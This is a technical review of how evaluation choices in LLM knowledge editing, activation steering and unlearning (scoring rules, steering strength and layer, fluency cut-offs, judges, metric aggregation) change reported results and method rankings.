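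The evidence supports the claim that success at writing an answer doesn't guarantee success at recognising it. This is narrower than Gu and colleagues' conclusion that the editing methods often leave the model's underlying memory unchanged. Multiple choice, true-or-false questions and negation each require skills besides knowing the fact, and an unedited model can fail at them too. These tests also estimate different quantities from free generation, so they need separate specification curves. An average of RLEdit's 72.5% and 41.9% would measure neither how often the model writes the edited answer nor how often it chooses it.

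### Have newer papers changed their scoring?

Some papers have moved away from teacher forcing. *EtCon* (2025) follows Yang and colleagues in letting the model write until it stops and having a judge mark the whole reply as correct or incorrect. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) uses a judge that scores replies from 0 to 5 and is instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt. A reply can get 3 points for completing the first step of a two-step question and then going off track, so any success rate would also depend on the minimum score the analyst counts as a success. But researchers still use teacher forcing. Gu and colleagues list UltraEdit, a 2026 method with the same lead author as their own paper, among the methods evaluated with it.

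Jung and colleagues score edits under both teacher forcing and free generation, and the two scores rank methods differently. After a long series of edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit has a reliability of 0.986 under teacher forcing and 0.201 in free generation. Their own method, GLIME, scores 0.958 and 0.772. In free generation, AlphaEdit also scores higher on reworded questions (0.389) than on the original prompts, whereas under teacher forcing it scores lower on the reworded questions. The original prompts are unfinished sentences and the reworded ones are proper questions, so this "generalisation" score partly measures which format suits the model.

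Even with free generation, the analyst must choose where to stop each reply and how to score it. Jung and colleagues stop each reply after 16 tokens and count it as correct if it contains the target. In one of their examples, WISE was supposed to make the model say that the film director Frank R. Strayer is a citizen of Canada, and the model wrote "Canada" over and over. They mark this reply as a failure in their discussion, but it passes their automatic rule. It would fail under the judge instructions that Yang and colleagues used.

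## How much do steering results depend on strength, layer, prompt and judge?

Some choices affect steering results far more than others. In recent experiments, a stricter fluency rule changed which method ranked first, and vectors taken from different positions in the same replies differed greatly in how well they worked. Replacing the judge changed the scores but not the outcome of the main comparisons.

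### How to build and add a steering vector

Most of these experiments use *contrastive activation addition* (CAA) or a close relative. The analyst collects N questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. A typical question asks whether the model would make a certain statement, with "(A) No" and "(B) Yes" as the options. The analyst runs the model on question i with each answer attached and records the activations at one layer, at the position of the answer letter. If these are h_i⁺ and h_i⁻, the steering vector is their average difference:

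v = (1/N) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻).

Suppose a model had only two numbers per activation, and two questions gave the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average, v, would be (3, 0), because the random variation in the second number cancels out. Any consistent difference remains in v, even if it is unrelated to the behaviour. Analysts therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, since v might otherwise just represent the letter "A". To steer, they add λv at the same layer, using a negative multiplier λ to steer away from the behaviour.

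### Three measures of the effect

A *logit* is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the logit difference m is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Three common measures use it:

- The change in logit difference is m with steering minus m without it, averaged over the test items.
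- The share of items pushed the wrong way is the fraction for which steering lowers m.
- The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the average m over a range of multipliers.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets of questions about behaviours and opinions. Steering raised the average logit difference but moved about a third of the items the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

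A share of 50% is about what a useless vector would produce. If v only made the model favour "A", it would help on the half of the items where A is the desired answer and hurt on the other half. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found such a bias even though they had balanced the letters when they built the vectors. Some behaviours were easier to steer when the desired answer was A, and others when it was B.

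Tan and colleagues' measure is the slope of m against the multiplier. They calculated it from seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, and it can depend on that range. For example, if m rose steadily from −3 to 2 as the multiplier went from −1.5 to 1, then fell to −3 at 1.5 because the steering was too strong, the slope would be 0.71 over all seven multipliers but 2 without the two outermost. When Tan and colleagues tried other ranges, the overall trends hardly changed.

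Some researchers average probabilities instead of logits. An item's logit and probability always move in the same direction, but the averages over several items can move in opposite directions, as an example with two invented items shows.

| Item | Logit difference | Change | Probability of the desired answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 8 | +4 | 98.2% → nearly 100% | +1.8 points |
| 2 | 0 → −2 | −2 | 50.0% → 11.9% | −38.1 points |
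| Average | | +1 | | −18.2 points |

Steering has the intended effect when measured in logits but the opposite effect when measured in probabilities. The logit measure counts shifts on items where the model had already settled on an answer, while the probability measure gives most weight to items where it was undecided. Probabilities are better for analyzing the answers users receive, and logits may be better for studying how the vector acts inside the model.

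### What counts as the same strength?

The length, or *norm*, of an activation varies between layers and models. Adding a vector of length 1 with a strength of 4 changes an activation of norm 10 by 40% of its length, but an activation of norm 100 by 4%. If the vector is at right angles to both activations, the first turns by about 22 degrees and the second by about 2.

This can determine the result of a comparison between layers. Suppose activations have norm 10 at an early layer and 100 at a late one. Suppose also that, at both layers, each increase in steering strength of 10% of the norm makes 5 more replies in 100 formal, and that the text turns to gibberish beyond 100%.

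| Strength | Early layer (norm 10) | Late layer (norm 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% of the norm: +20 points | 4% of the norm: +2 points |
| 20 | 200% of the norm: gibberish | 20% of the norm: +10 points |

The early layer looks ten times better at strength 4 and useless at strength 20, although the two layers respond identically to the same relative push. The same thing can happen when an analyst compares two models, or compares two methods when only one rescales its vectors to length 1.

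Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, avoid this problem by multiplying the strength by the norm of each token's activation:

h ← h + α‖h‖v̂,

where v̂ has length 1. An α of 0.4 then means 40% everywhere. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, keeps the added vector the same for every token and reports its length relative to the average activation at that layer. These are different interventions. If half the tokens have norm 10 and half have norm 90, a vector of length 10 is 20% of the average norm, but 100% of the small activations and 11% of the large ones.

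Some methods have strengths that are harder to convert. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) builds vectors from the features of a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many components. The coefficients ranged from −180 to 300 on one model, and Morise warns that they are not comparable with those used on the other model because the two autoencoders scale their features differently.

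A relative scale makes strengths comparable but doesn't identify the best one. When Xenos and colleagues tuned CAA on Llama-3.1-8B for 50 concepts, such as fishing or dog training, the best α ranged from 0.1 to 1. Without a dose-response curve for each method, comparing methods at one strength, even a relative one, may mostly show which method happened to suit that strength.

### Choosing the layer

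Analysts usually choose a layer by steering at many of them and keeping the one with the largest effect on validation data. The best layer depends on the model. Raj found that the best layers for seven behaviours were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models, but 63% to 70% through Qwen2.5-7B. A team that copied its layer from a paper on Llama could wrongly conclude that Qwen is hard to steer.

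Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a cheaper way to choose. They project the training activations onto the steering direction and calculate how well the two kinds of answer separate, using the *discriminability index*

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)).

Ranking layers by d′ needs no steered replies, while a full search over 22 layers and five strengths needs 110 runs for each behaviour. The table shows the median share of the full search's improvement achieved by steering only at the layer with the highest d′, or at the best of the top three, across five behaviours and three models.

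| Test | Where the activations come from | Top layer | Best of top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token before the reply | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The position from which vectors are taken affects the steering result as well as the choice of layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering towards hallucination reached 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1 with vectors averaged over the reply, and 0.97 with vectors from just before the reply. With vectors from the reply's last token, even the full search reached only 0.39. Published work has used all three options, so a team could choose last-token vectors in good faith and conclude that this behaviour is hard to steer.

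Smaller differences are harder to interpret. The multiple-choice tests had 50 items each, so the standard error for a proportion near one half is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. The median gap between the full search and the top-d′ layer was 4 points, or two questions. A gap that small can't establish that one layer is better, even when both are tested on the same questions. The gap for hallucination on Gemma-2-9B was large enough to take seriously, with the full search reaching 96% and the best of the top three layers reaching 76%.

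Choosing the best of many settings on a small sample also inflates its score. If 22 layers worked equally well and their errors were independent, the best of them would score about 1.9 standard errors too high, or some 13 points with 50 items. Real layers are tested on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller. Hundia and colleagues keep this excess out of their reported results by choosing settings on validation items and measuring accuracy on separate ones. Xenos and colleagues cross-validated their method's other settings but chose each strength by its score on the evaluation prompts. Every method had the same chance to benefit from this, but methods with more erratic scores probably gained more.

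In the free-text experiments, unsteered Llama scored 0.30, 0.33 and 0.39 for short-sighted choices in three sets of runs, each studying a different kind of vector. The kind of vector should not affect unsteered scores, so the prompts, the generated text or the judge's ratings must have varied. A steering gain of less than about 0.1 on this test therefore needs repeated runs before it is good evidence of an effect.

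### Fluency cut-offs

Strong steering often garbles text, and a judge may mistake the garbled text for success, for example by rating nonsense as hallucination. Many researchers therefore set a minimum fluency and report the strongest effect among the settings that meet it.

Xenos and colleagues show how results change with the minimum scores required for fluency and relevance to the prompt. They compared their method, CCS, with six others on the "Big Five" personality traits, requiring at least 85 out of 100 on both measures. CCS tries to remove from the steering vector whatever the target shares with other concepts. Of the other methods, Linear-AcT reshapes the activations at several layers, and PCA steers along the main directions in which the target's activations vary. The numbers are percentage increases over the unsteered model, averaged over three models.

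| Method | Cut-off 70 | Cut-off 80 | Cut-off 85 | Cut-off 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +34 | +29 | +29 | +17 |
| Linear-AcT | +25 | +24 | +24 | +25 |
| PCA | +26 | +22 | +20 | +14 |
| CAA | +22 | +20 | +18 | +18 |

CCS leads until the cut-off reaches 90, when it drops to third. But the averages in the last column don't all cover the same traits. On one of the models, no strength of Linear-AcT met the strictest cut-off for one of the five traits, so its average covers only the other four. This also explains how its score could rise. With a fixed set of traits, a stricter cut-off only removes options, so the best remaining effect should fall or stay the same. Possible fixes are to count the missing trait as no improvement or to compare all methods only on the traits they share.

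AxBench, a steering benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can work a concept into replies to unrelated instructions. A judge rates the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance from 0 to 2, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. In one example from the AxBench paper, a steered reply ignored a question about quarterly profits and lectured on accountability, the target concept. Its ratings of 1, 2 and 0 have an arithmetic mean of 1, but a harmonic mean of 0. A reply that answered the question without mentioning accountability, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, would have a higher arithmetic mean of 1.33. The harmonic mean gives both replies 0, which makes sense because neither combines the concept with an answer to the question.

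| Method | No cut-off | Cut-off 1.2 | Cut-off 1.4 | Cut-off 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +404% | +303% | +193% | +91% |
| Linear-AcT | +198% | +162% | +128% | +74% |
| PCA | +193% | +138% | +96% | +87% |
| CAA | +143% | +101% | +67% | +48% |
| Concepts left | 50 | 50 | 45 | 11 |

CCS leads throughout, but its advantage shrinks from 206 percentage points to 4, and the last column is based on 11 concepts. Xenos and colleagues write that the order of the methods stays the same at every cut-off, but in their figures PCA overtakes Linear-AcT at 1.6. The claim that CCS wins is much more robust than any claim about which method comes second.

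Percentage increases also make some benchmarks look easier to steer than others. On Llama, CCS raised the AxBench score from 0.16 to 0.78 and the personality score from 66.9 to 83.1, increases of 388% and 24%. But the maximum scores are 2 and 100, so CCS achieved 34% of the possible increase on AxBench and 49% on personality. By this measure, the personality gain is larger.

Other papers use different fluency cut-offs. Morise required an average score for fluency and format of 4.5 out of 5 on Llama and 4.9 on Gemma, so the best results for the two models had to meet different standards. Hundia and colleagues accepted a layer and strength if more than 28 of 32 replies were at least somewhat fluent. A setting that produces fluent text 90% of the time would have a 60% chance of passing. Elsewhere, they describe the excluded settings as those with more than four non-fluent replies, which would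 let 28 out of 32 pass and raise that chance to 79%. They did not test other cut-offs, but they report that in most settings either very few replies or a large majority were garbled. If so, nearby cut-offs would exclude nearly the same settings.

### Behaviour-capability frontiers

Fluent text can still contain more mistakes. Raj limits the loss of ability directly, and then looks for the strongest steering that stays within the limit:

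1. Choose the layer with the largest effect on behaviour.
2. At that layer, measure how each strength changes accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.
3. Keep a strength only if the lower confidence bound for the change is within the budget (a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points) on all three tests.
4. Pick the remaining strength with the largest effect on behaviour, and fix it.
5. Measure behaviour and accuracy again on new items.

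The *frontier* is the largest behavioural effect available at each budget for lost accuracy. Raj calculated it for every combination of four models, seven behaviours and both steering directions, 56 cases in all. A case passed the final check if the effect was still clearly positive and the loss of accuracy was still within budget.

| Budget | Cases with a usable strength | Passed the final check | Share of usable cases | Share of all 56 |
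|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj reports the shares of usable cases, which measure how often a chosen setting holds up. The last column is a new calculation from the same counts and measures how often steering is possible at all within the budget. The two measures differ by more than a factor of two at the strictest budget.

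An intervention can fail the 1-point limit without lowering accuracy by 1 point, so the low success rate there doesn't show that steering usually does more harm than that. Suppose an intervention turns 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, for no net harm. The standard error of the change is √(0.10 / 1,500), or 0.8 points, so the lower confidence bound is about 1.3 to 1.6 points below zero. The intervention would typically fail a 1-point limit and pass a 3-point one. Raj also notes that cautious confidence bounds may explain some of the failures.

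A frontier covers only the abilities that the analyst chose to protect. The settings that met the 3-point budget on the protected tests lowered accuracy on school mathematics, which was not protected, by an average of 10 points. The drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases because each had just 64 mathematics questions, but the average was still far over the budget.

### Do steering vectors survive a change of prompt?

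Tan and colleagues found that some steering vectors were brittle to reasonable changes in the prompt, while Braun and colleagues found that the type of prompt had only a limited influence. These findings are compatible because the studies changed prompts at different stages.

| | Tan and colleagues (2024) | Braun and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt used to build the vector | Usually the default one | Seven types |
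| Prompt used during steering | Default, or with added text for or against the behaviour | The same format throughout |
| Models | Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat |

In the earlier study, researchers added text to either the user's message or the system message (the developer's standing instructions), for example telling the model that humans were or were not watching it. Vectors that worked well under the default prompt usually worked under the others too. The rank correlation between the slopes was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, where 1 means the behaviours kept exactly the same order. Steering was weaker on average under the changed prompts, and for several behaviours it transferred poorly. Transfer tended to be worse when the new prompt also changed the unsteered model's answers.

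Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors from seven types of text, each with a different combination of an attached answer, an instruction and five worked examples. The resulting vectors often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). Yet they performed about equally well on average, and no type was consistently best.

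That conclusion is about averages over 36 datasets. For the six that were hardest to steer, the average effect was negative with some prompt types and positive with others, so a study of one such behaviour could report success or failure depending on the prompt type. Vector length may also matter. Tan and colleagues rescaled vectors from different prompts to the same length before comparing them. Without this rescaling, vectors applied at a fixed multiplier of 1 can differ in strength as well as direction.

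Neither study shows what happens when both prompts change. Combining the seven ways of building a vector with the earlier study's five prompt conditions would give 35 specifications per behaviour, few enough to run them all.

The content of the examples can matter more than their format. Xenos and colleagues built vectors for ten concepts, both from examples with a natural mix of topics and from sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. One simple method subtracts the average activation over all concepts from the average for a single concept. Its AxBench score fell from 0.565 with the mixed examples to 0.306 with the skewed ones, which produced vectors that pointed largely towards the topic (cosine similarity 0.85). The score for CCS fell by only 12%.

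In another experiment, stricter instructions for writing the examples used to build steering vectors made little difference. Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, steered three models towards workplace values such as confidentiality and innovation. They built vectors from replies written under either a short list of values or a stricter version with definitions and firmer wording. With the simplest form of the method, the stricter version lowered the score by 0.5 points on Qwen and 1.7 on Mistral, and raised it by 0.2 on Phi. With 800 test scenarios, the standard error of each score is about 1.7 points, so these results don't show that either version is better.

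### Multiple choice and free text

Much of the evidence on steering comes from multiple-choice questions, which are easy to score. Tan and colleagues used them partly because earlier work had found that their results generally agree with those from free text. Raj tested this by taking settings chosen on multiple-choice questions and having a judge rate the resulting free-text replies from 0 to 4.

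| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as intended. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, so a vector that reduces hallucination on multiple-choice questions may increase it in ordinary use. The size of the increase is uncertain because Raj used 24 prompts per behaviour and model and had not checked the judge against people. Still, as in editing, the two formats need separate specification curves.

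### Does another judge agree?

Xenos and colleagues had 23 people rate 296 replies from four steering methods and the unsteered model, using the same scales as their LLM judge. The people and the judge ranked the five in the same order, and both gave CCS a score of 1.01.

The human raters and the judge agreed much less about individual replies. The rank correlation was 0.55 for the presence of the concept and only 0.19 for fluency, partly because people rated nearly everything as fluent. People gave 77% of the replies the top fluency rating, while the judge gave 59% the middle rating and so at most 41% the top one. A rule that accepts only top-rated replies would therefore keep nearly twice as many under human ratings. Changing the judge can therefore greatly affect how many replies pass a fluency cut-off, even when it has little effect on a ranking based on average scores.

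Mittal and colleagues tried a second judge because their main one had also helped select the examples for building the vectors, so steering might have tuned the models to that judge in particular. A different model rescored 12 runs and agreed with the main judge on 87.6% of the labels. All nine comparisons the researchers checked kept their direction and statistical significance. Two human annotators labelled a smaller set. The main judge agreed with each of them (κ of 0.40 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) more than they agreed with each other (0.25). This supports the comparisons, but it suggests that people often disagree about whether a reply respects a value.

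The method of combining the labels mattered more. Each scenario involves several values. On Qwen, adding steering to a prompt that lists the values raised the share of scenarios in which the model respected all of them from 67.4% to 69.6%, but the share of individual values it respected stayed at 89.4%. Both results are possible if the remaining failures fell in fewer scenarios. The all-or-nothing score suits an organisation that finds a reply unacceptable if it violates any value. Depending on which score they see, readers could conclude that steering helped or that it did nothing.

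### Random directions, prompting and more models

Raj also compared the learned vectors with placebo interventions across 109 combinations of model, behaviour, layer and strength. On new items, the real vectors raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points. Three controls had effects near zero: random directions of the same length, vectors built after shuffling which answer showed the behaviour, and random directions strong enough to disturb unrelated text as much as the real vectors did. The third control addresses the concern that random directions of the same length are too weak a placebo. These results show that the learned direction matters, at least for multiple-choice answers.

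Asking the model for the behaviour is a tougher baseline. On AxBench, a short instruction to include the concept scored 0.97 on Llama, compared with 0.78 for CCS, the best steering method. But on the personality test, CCS scored 83.1 and the instruction 75.2. Whether steering beats prompting therefore depends on the benchmark, even with the same model and method.

Most of these experiments used between one and four models, nearly all with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. However, the paper tested DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which insert an internal representation of a task, rather than contrastive steering vectors.

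For contrastive vectors, Tan and colleagues found that the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both of their main models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so it is reasonable to guess which behaviours will respond in a new model. The correlation doesn't show how large the effect will be, because two models can rank behaviours identically even if one barely responds to steering.

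## How much do unlearning results depend on metrics, thresholds and seeds?

Researchers can rank the same unlearned models in nearly opposite orders, depending on whether they define success as retaining less knowledge or as resembling a model that was never trained on the data. The ranking can also change with how they average scores, the question format and the random seeds used to produce the models.

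### Knowing less or resembling the retain model

TOFU, one of the most popular unlearning benchmarks, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn a forget set, such as the 400 questions about 20 of the authors. The other 3,600 questions form the retain set, and a model trained only on those is the retain model.

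The retain model doesn't score zero on the forget set, because it has learned how answers in this dataset are phrased and can guess that an author born in Accra has a Ghanaian name. An unlearning method that pushes the score below the retain model's has removed more measurable knowledge but has overshot the standard of comparison. "Less knowledge" and "closer to the retain model" are therefore different estimands, and they suit different purposes. A developer removing hazardous knowledge may want as little of it left as possible. For privacy, overshooting is a fault, because unusually low scores on one person's data reveal that the model was once trained on it.

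*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) applied eight unlearning methods to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Its forgetting score is 0 for the model before unlearning and rises towards 1 as measurable knowledge disappears. The retain model scores 0.31. The distances and ranks in the table are new calculations from the published scores.

| Method | What it trains the model to do on the forget set | Forgetting score | Rank by less knowledge | Distance from 0.31 | Rank by closeness |
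|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Make the correct answers less likely | 0.97 | 1 | 0.66 | 8 |
| AltPO | Prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.63 | 2 | 0.32 | 7 |
| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.56 | 3 | 0.25 | 6 |
| NPO | Avoid the answers, with a more stable objective than GradDiff | 0.52 | 4 | 0.21 | 4 |
| RMU | Replace its internal activations with a random pattern | 0.47 | 5 | 0.16 | 3 |
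| SimNPO | A variant of NPO | 0.32 | 6 | 0.01 | 1 |
| UNDIAL | Lower its confidence in the answer's tokens | 0.27 | 7 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IdkNLL | Write "I don't know" | 0.08 | 8 | 0.23 | 5 |

GradDiff falls from first place to last. The two estimands need separate multiverses. Similar values on one summary score are only weak evidence that two models are alike, because the models can have the same average while getting different facts right.

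### Which metrics detect knowledge?

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 metrics on models whose knowledge they controlled. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts, using the original questions, versions with reworded answers, or biographies. They trained another 30 without those facts, using the retain set alone, the retain set plus wrong answers to the forget-set questions, or the retain set plus biographies of real celebrities. Each group covered every combination of its three kinds of data, five learning rates and two training lengths.

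A metric's *faithfulness* is the probability that a randomly chosen model with the knowledge scores higher than a randomly chosen model without it. This probability is the AUC-ROC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. The word-overlap score ROUGE reaches 0.79, so it puts roughly one in five pairs in the wrong order.

*Robustness* measures whether a finding of successful unlearning survives two stress tests. The first is quantisation, which stores the model's weights with less precision to save memory. This can't add knowledge, so a metric that finds more knowledge afterwards must have missed some before:

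Q = min(score before / score after, 1).

A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 gives Q = 0.5. (The paper's text labels the two scores the other way round, which would reward the rise that the test is meant to catch.) In the second test, both the unlearned model and the retain model train briefly on the forget set:

R = min(retain model's gain / unlearned model's gain, 1).

If the retain model gains 0.2 and the unlearned model gains 0.4, R is 0.5. The unlearned model learned the facts faster than the retain model did, so it probably still had traces of them that the metric had missed.

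Dorna and colleagues combine Q and R by their harmonic mean, 2QR/(Q + R), which stays close to the lower value when the two are far apart. They then take the harmonic mean of that result and faithfulness. The table shows six of the 12 metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Q | R | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model must see before it completes the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
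| Exact memorisation | Share of tokens it gets right under teacher forcing | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the right answer compared with a similar wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (loss) | Whether the model finds the text unusually predictable | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

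Paraphrased probability has the lowest faithfulness of all 12 metrics but ties for third overall because of its excellent relearning score, so it is one of the four metrics used for the forgetting score. The privacy score compares the unlearned model with the retain model on four membership-inference tests, which estimate whether a text was in the training data. These four tests have the lowest robustness of the 12 metrics.

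Both of the top metrics use teacher forcing, which gives the model part of the correct answer. This inflates success rates in editing, but it can be admissible in unlearning, where an auditor has the answers and wants to find any trace of leftover knowledge.

The robustness scores also depend on two filters. Dorna and colleagues excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility, a combined score for the retain set, real authors and general facts. They also excluded models that did not count as unlearned under the metric being tested. Without the utility filter, the metrics were even less robust to quantisation. This filter makes sense for models that someone might deploy, but a different limit would have produced different scores.

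### Three ways to combine the same scores

Dorna and colleagues ranked the eight methods by the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, and also published a ranking without privacy. The arithmetic means below are a new calculation from their scores, and ranks are in brackets.

| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Harmonic mean | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
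| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1) | 0.65 (1) | 0.49 (6) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2) | 0.53 (4) | 0.53 (5) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3) | 0.51 (7) | 0.40 (7) |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.55 (3) | 0.76 (2) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.39 (8) | 0.14 (8) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (4–6) | 0.52 (5–6) | 0.69 (4) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7) | 0.52 (5–6) | 0.71 (3) |
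| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 (8) | 0.59 (2) | 0.87 (1) |

Replacing the harmonic mean with the arithmetic mean keeps SimNPO first but moves GradDiff from last to second and RMU from second to fourth. Under the arithmetic mean, RMU leads NPO and IdkDPO by only 0.003, which is less than the rounding error in the published scores.

A good reason to use the harmonic mean is that it gives the model before unlearning a score of 0. That model's individual scores are 0, 0.10 and 1.00, so its arithmetic mean is 0.37, almost as high as IdkNLL's, even though it has not unlearned anything. But the harmonic mean also exaggerates differences between very low scores. NPO's privacy score of 0.06 and GradDiff's of 0.003 both indicate failure, yet the difference between them largely accounts for the gap between their harmonic means, 0.15 and 0.01.

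Leaving out privacy changes the estimand to something close to "less knowledge". The retain model would then score only 0.47, below six of the eight methods, so the ranking can't measure how closely a method approaches the retain model. (The paper's table instead repeats 0.58, the retain model's three-score value.)

A utility threshold would change the ranking again. If the 20% limit from the metric tests also applied to the utility scores in this table, it would exclude RMU, UNDIAL and GradDiff. GradDiff would miss the limit by one point, and a 25% limit would include it.

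Analysts also choose how to tune each method. Dorna and colleagues describe 27 trials per method, although the settings they list come to 20 for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO. They picked each method's settings by the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, leaving out privacy because measuring it requires a retain model, which developers don't normally have. That reason makes the rule admissible, but they still tuned methods for one estimand and then ranked them partly on another. With gentler settings, GradDiff might have forgotten less and ranked higher. To find out, an analyst would have to repeat the tuning under each selection rule.

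### Harmless changes to the questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, changed benchmark questions in ways that should not matter. In TOFU, they asked about two authors at once, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. A retrained model invented something about the first and answered correctly about the second. A model trained to refuse forget-set questions refused to answer about either. ECO, which first classifies each question as "forget" or "retain", sometimes answered both correctly but more often refused both. Gradient ascent, which makes forget-set answers less likely, had a lower score on single questions, but its score barely dropped when the questions were paired.

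The WMDP benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge, and ordinary MMLU questions to check that the model still knows other things. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the material to be unlearned. The original model generally did slightly better on the modified questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. The same change reduced the accuracy of a model that had undergone unlearning with RMU by 28%, to nearly the level of random guessing.

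The swap is an admissible variation of the retain test because it doesn't hurt a model that has unlearned nothing. An analyst who included it would conclude that RMU had damaged the model far more than it appears from the standard questions. Pairing questions is more debatable because it also tests whether a model can handle two requests at once, but the retrained model could do that.

Thaker and colleagues also passed TOFU without changing the model. Their filter searched each question and answer for the names of forget-set authors and replaced any match with a refusal. It blocked 99.7% of questions in the largest forget set and changed no correct retain-set answers. ECO's success on WMDP had a similar weakness. The evaluation software began each question with its subject, and only the retained subjects had names like "college biology". Without that opening phrase, ECO's classifier was right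 37% of the time, worse than chance. Varying the prompt template would have exposed the problem.

### Multiple-choice or open-ended questions?

On WMDP, NPO and RMU look equally successful when tested with multiple-choice questions, but not when the models write their own answers. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) measured multiple-choice accuracies of 28% for NPO and 27% for RMU, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then had the models write answers and used another model to judge whether the correct answer followed from each reply. It did for 70% of the original model's replies, 16% of RMU's and 2% of NPO's.

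NPO therefore seems to win the open-ended test, but its replies were often gibberish, and in one example it repeated the same meaningless string. It also scored lower than RMU on MMLU (46% against 60%) and did worse at following instructions and solving maths problems. An open-ended test that counts every failed reply as forgetting gives a broken model a good score, much as a steering judge can score garbled text as a success.

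The choice of judge made less difference. Fan and colleagues compared three judges: two models built to detect whether one text follows from another, and a general-purpose LLM. RMU scored 16%, 17% and 12%, while NPO scored 1% or 2%. ELM, which trains a model to answer like a novice, left more knowledge than RMU under all three judges (31% to 40%).

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the answer format can change even the direction of an effect. They measured how often adding a short prompt drew out the correct answer, before and after unlearning. When the model had to choose among four letters, NPO and RMU both reduced the success rate slightly. When the correct letter had to be more probable than every other token, both reduced it greatly. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate but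 NPO tended to raise it.

In another test, Feng and colleagues tried to recover unlearned biology knowledge with a specially optimised prompt. The model then got 53.9% of questions right in multiple-choice form but only 26.3% in open-ended form. These scores aren't directly comparable, because guessing gives 25% on the first test and probably close to nothing on the second. A standard correction for guessing turns 53.9% into (53.9 − 25) / 75, or about 39%. The gap then shrinks from 28 points to 12, which is still large enough to matter.

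### Tests that teach the answers

A stress test can understate unlearning by giving the model information it didn't have. Feng and colleagues showed this with Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU's fictional authors were invented. They trained it on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of these authors, and its accuracy on questions about the others rose significantly. It can't have recovered forgotten facts, so it must have learned regularities in the questions, such as what a correct option tends to look like. If an unlearned model improves in the same way after retraining, the improvement doesn't prove that it remembered anything. The formula for R allows for this by comparing the unlearned model's gain with the retain model's.

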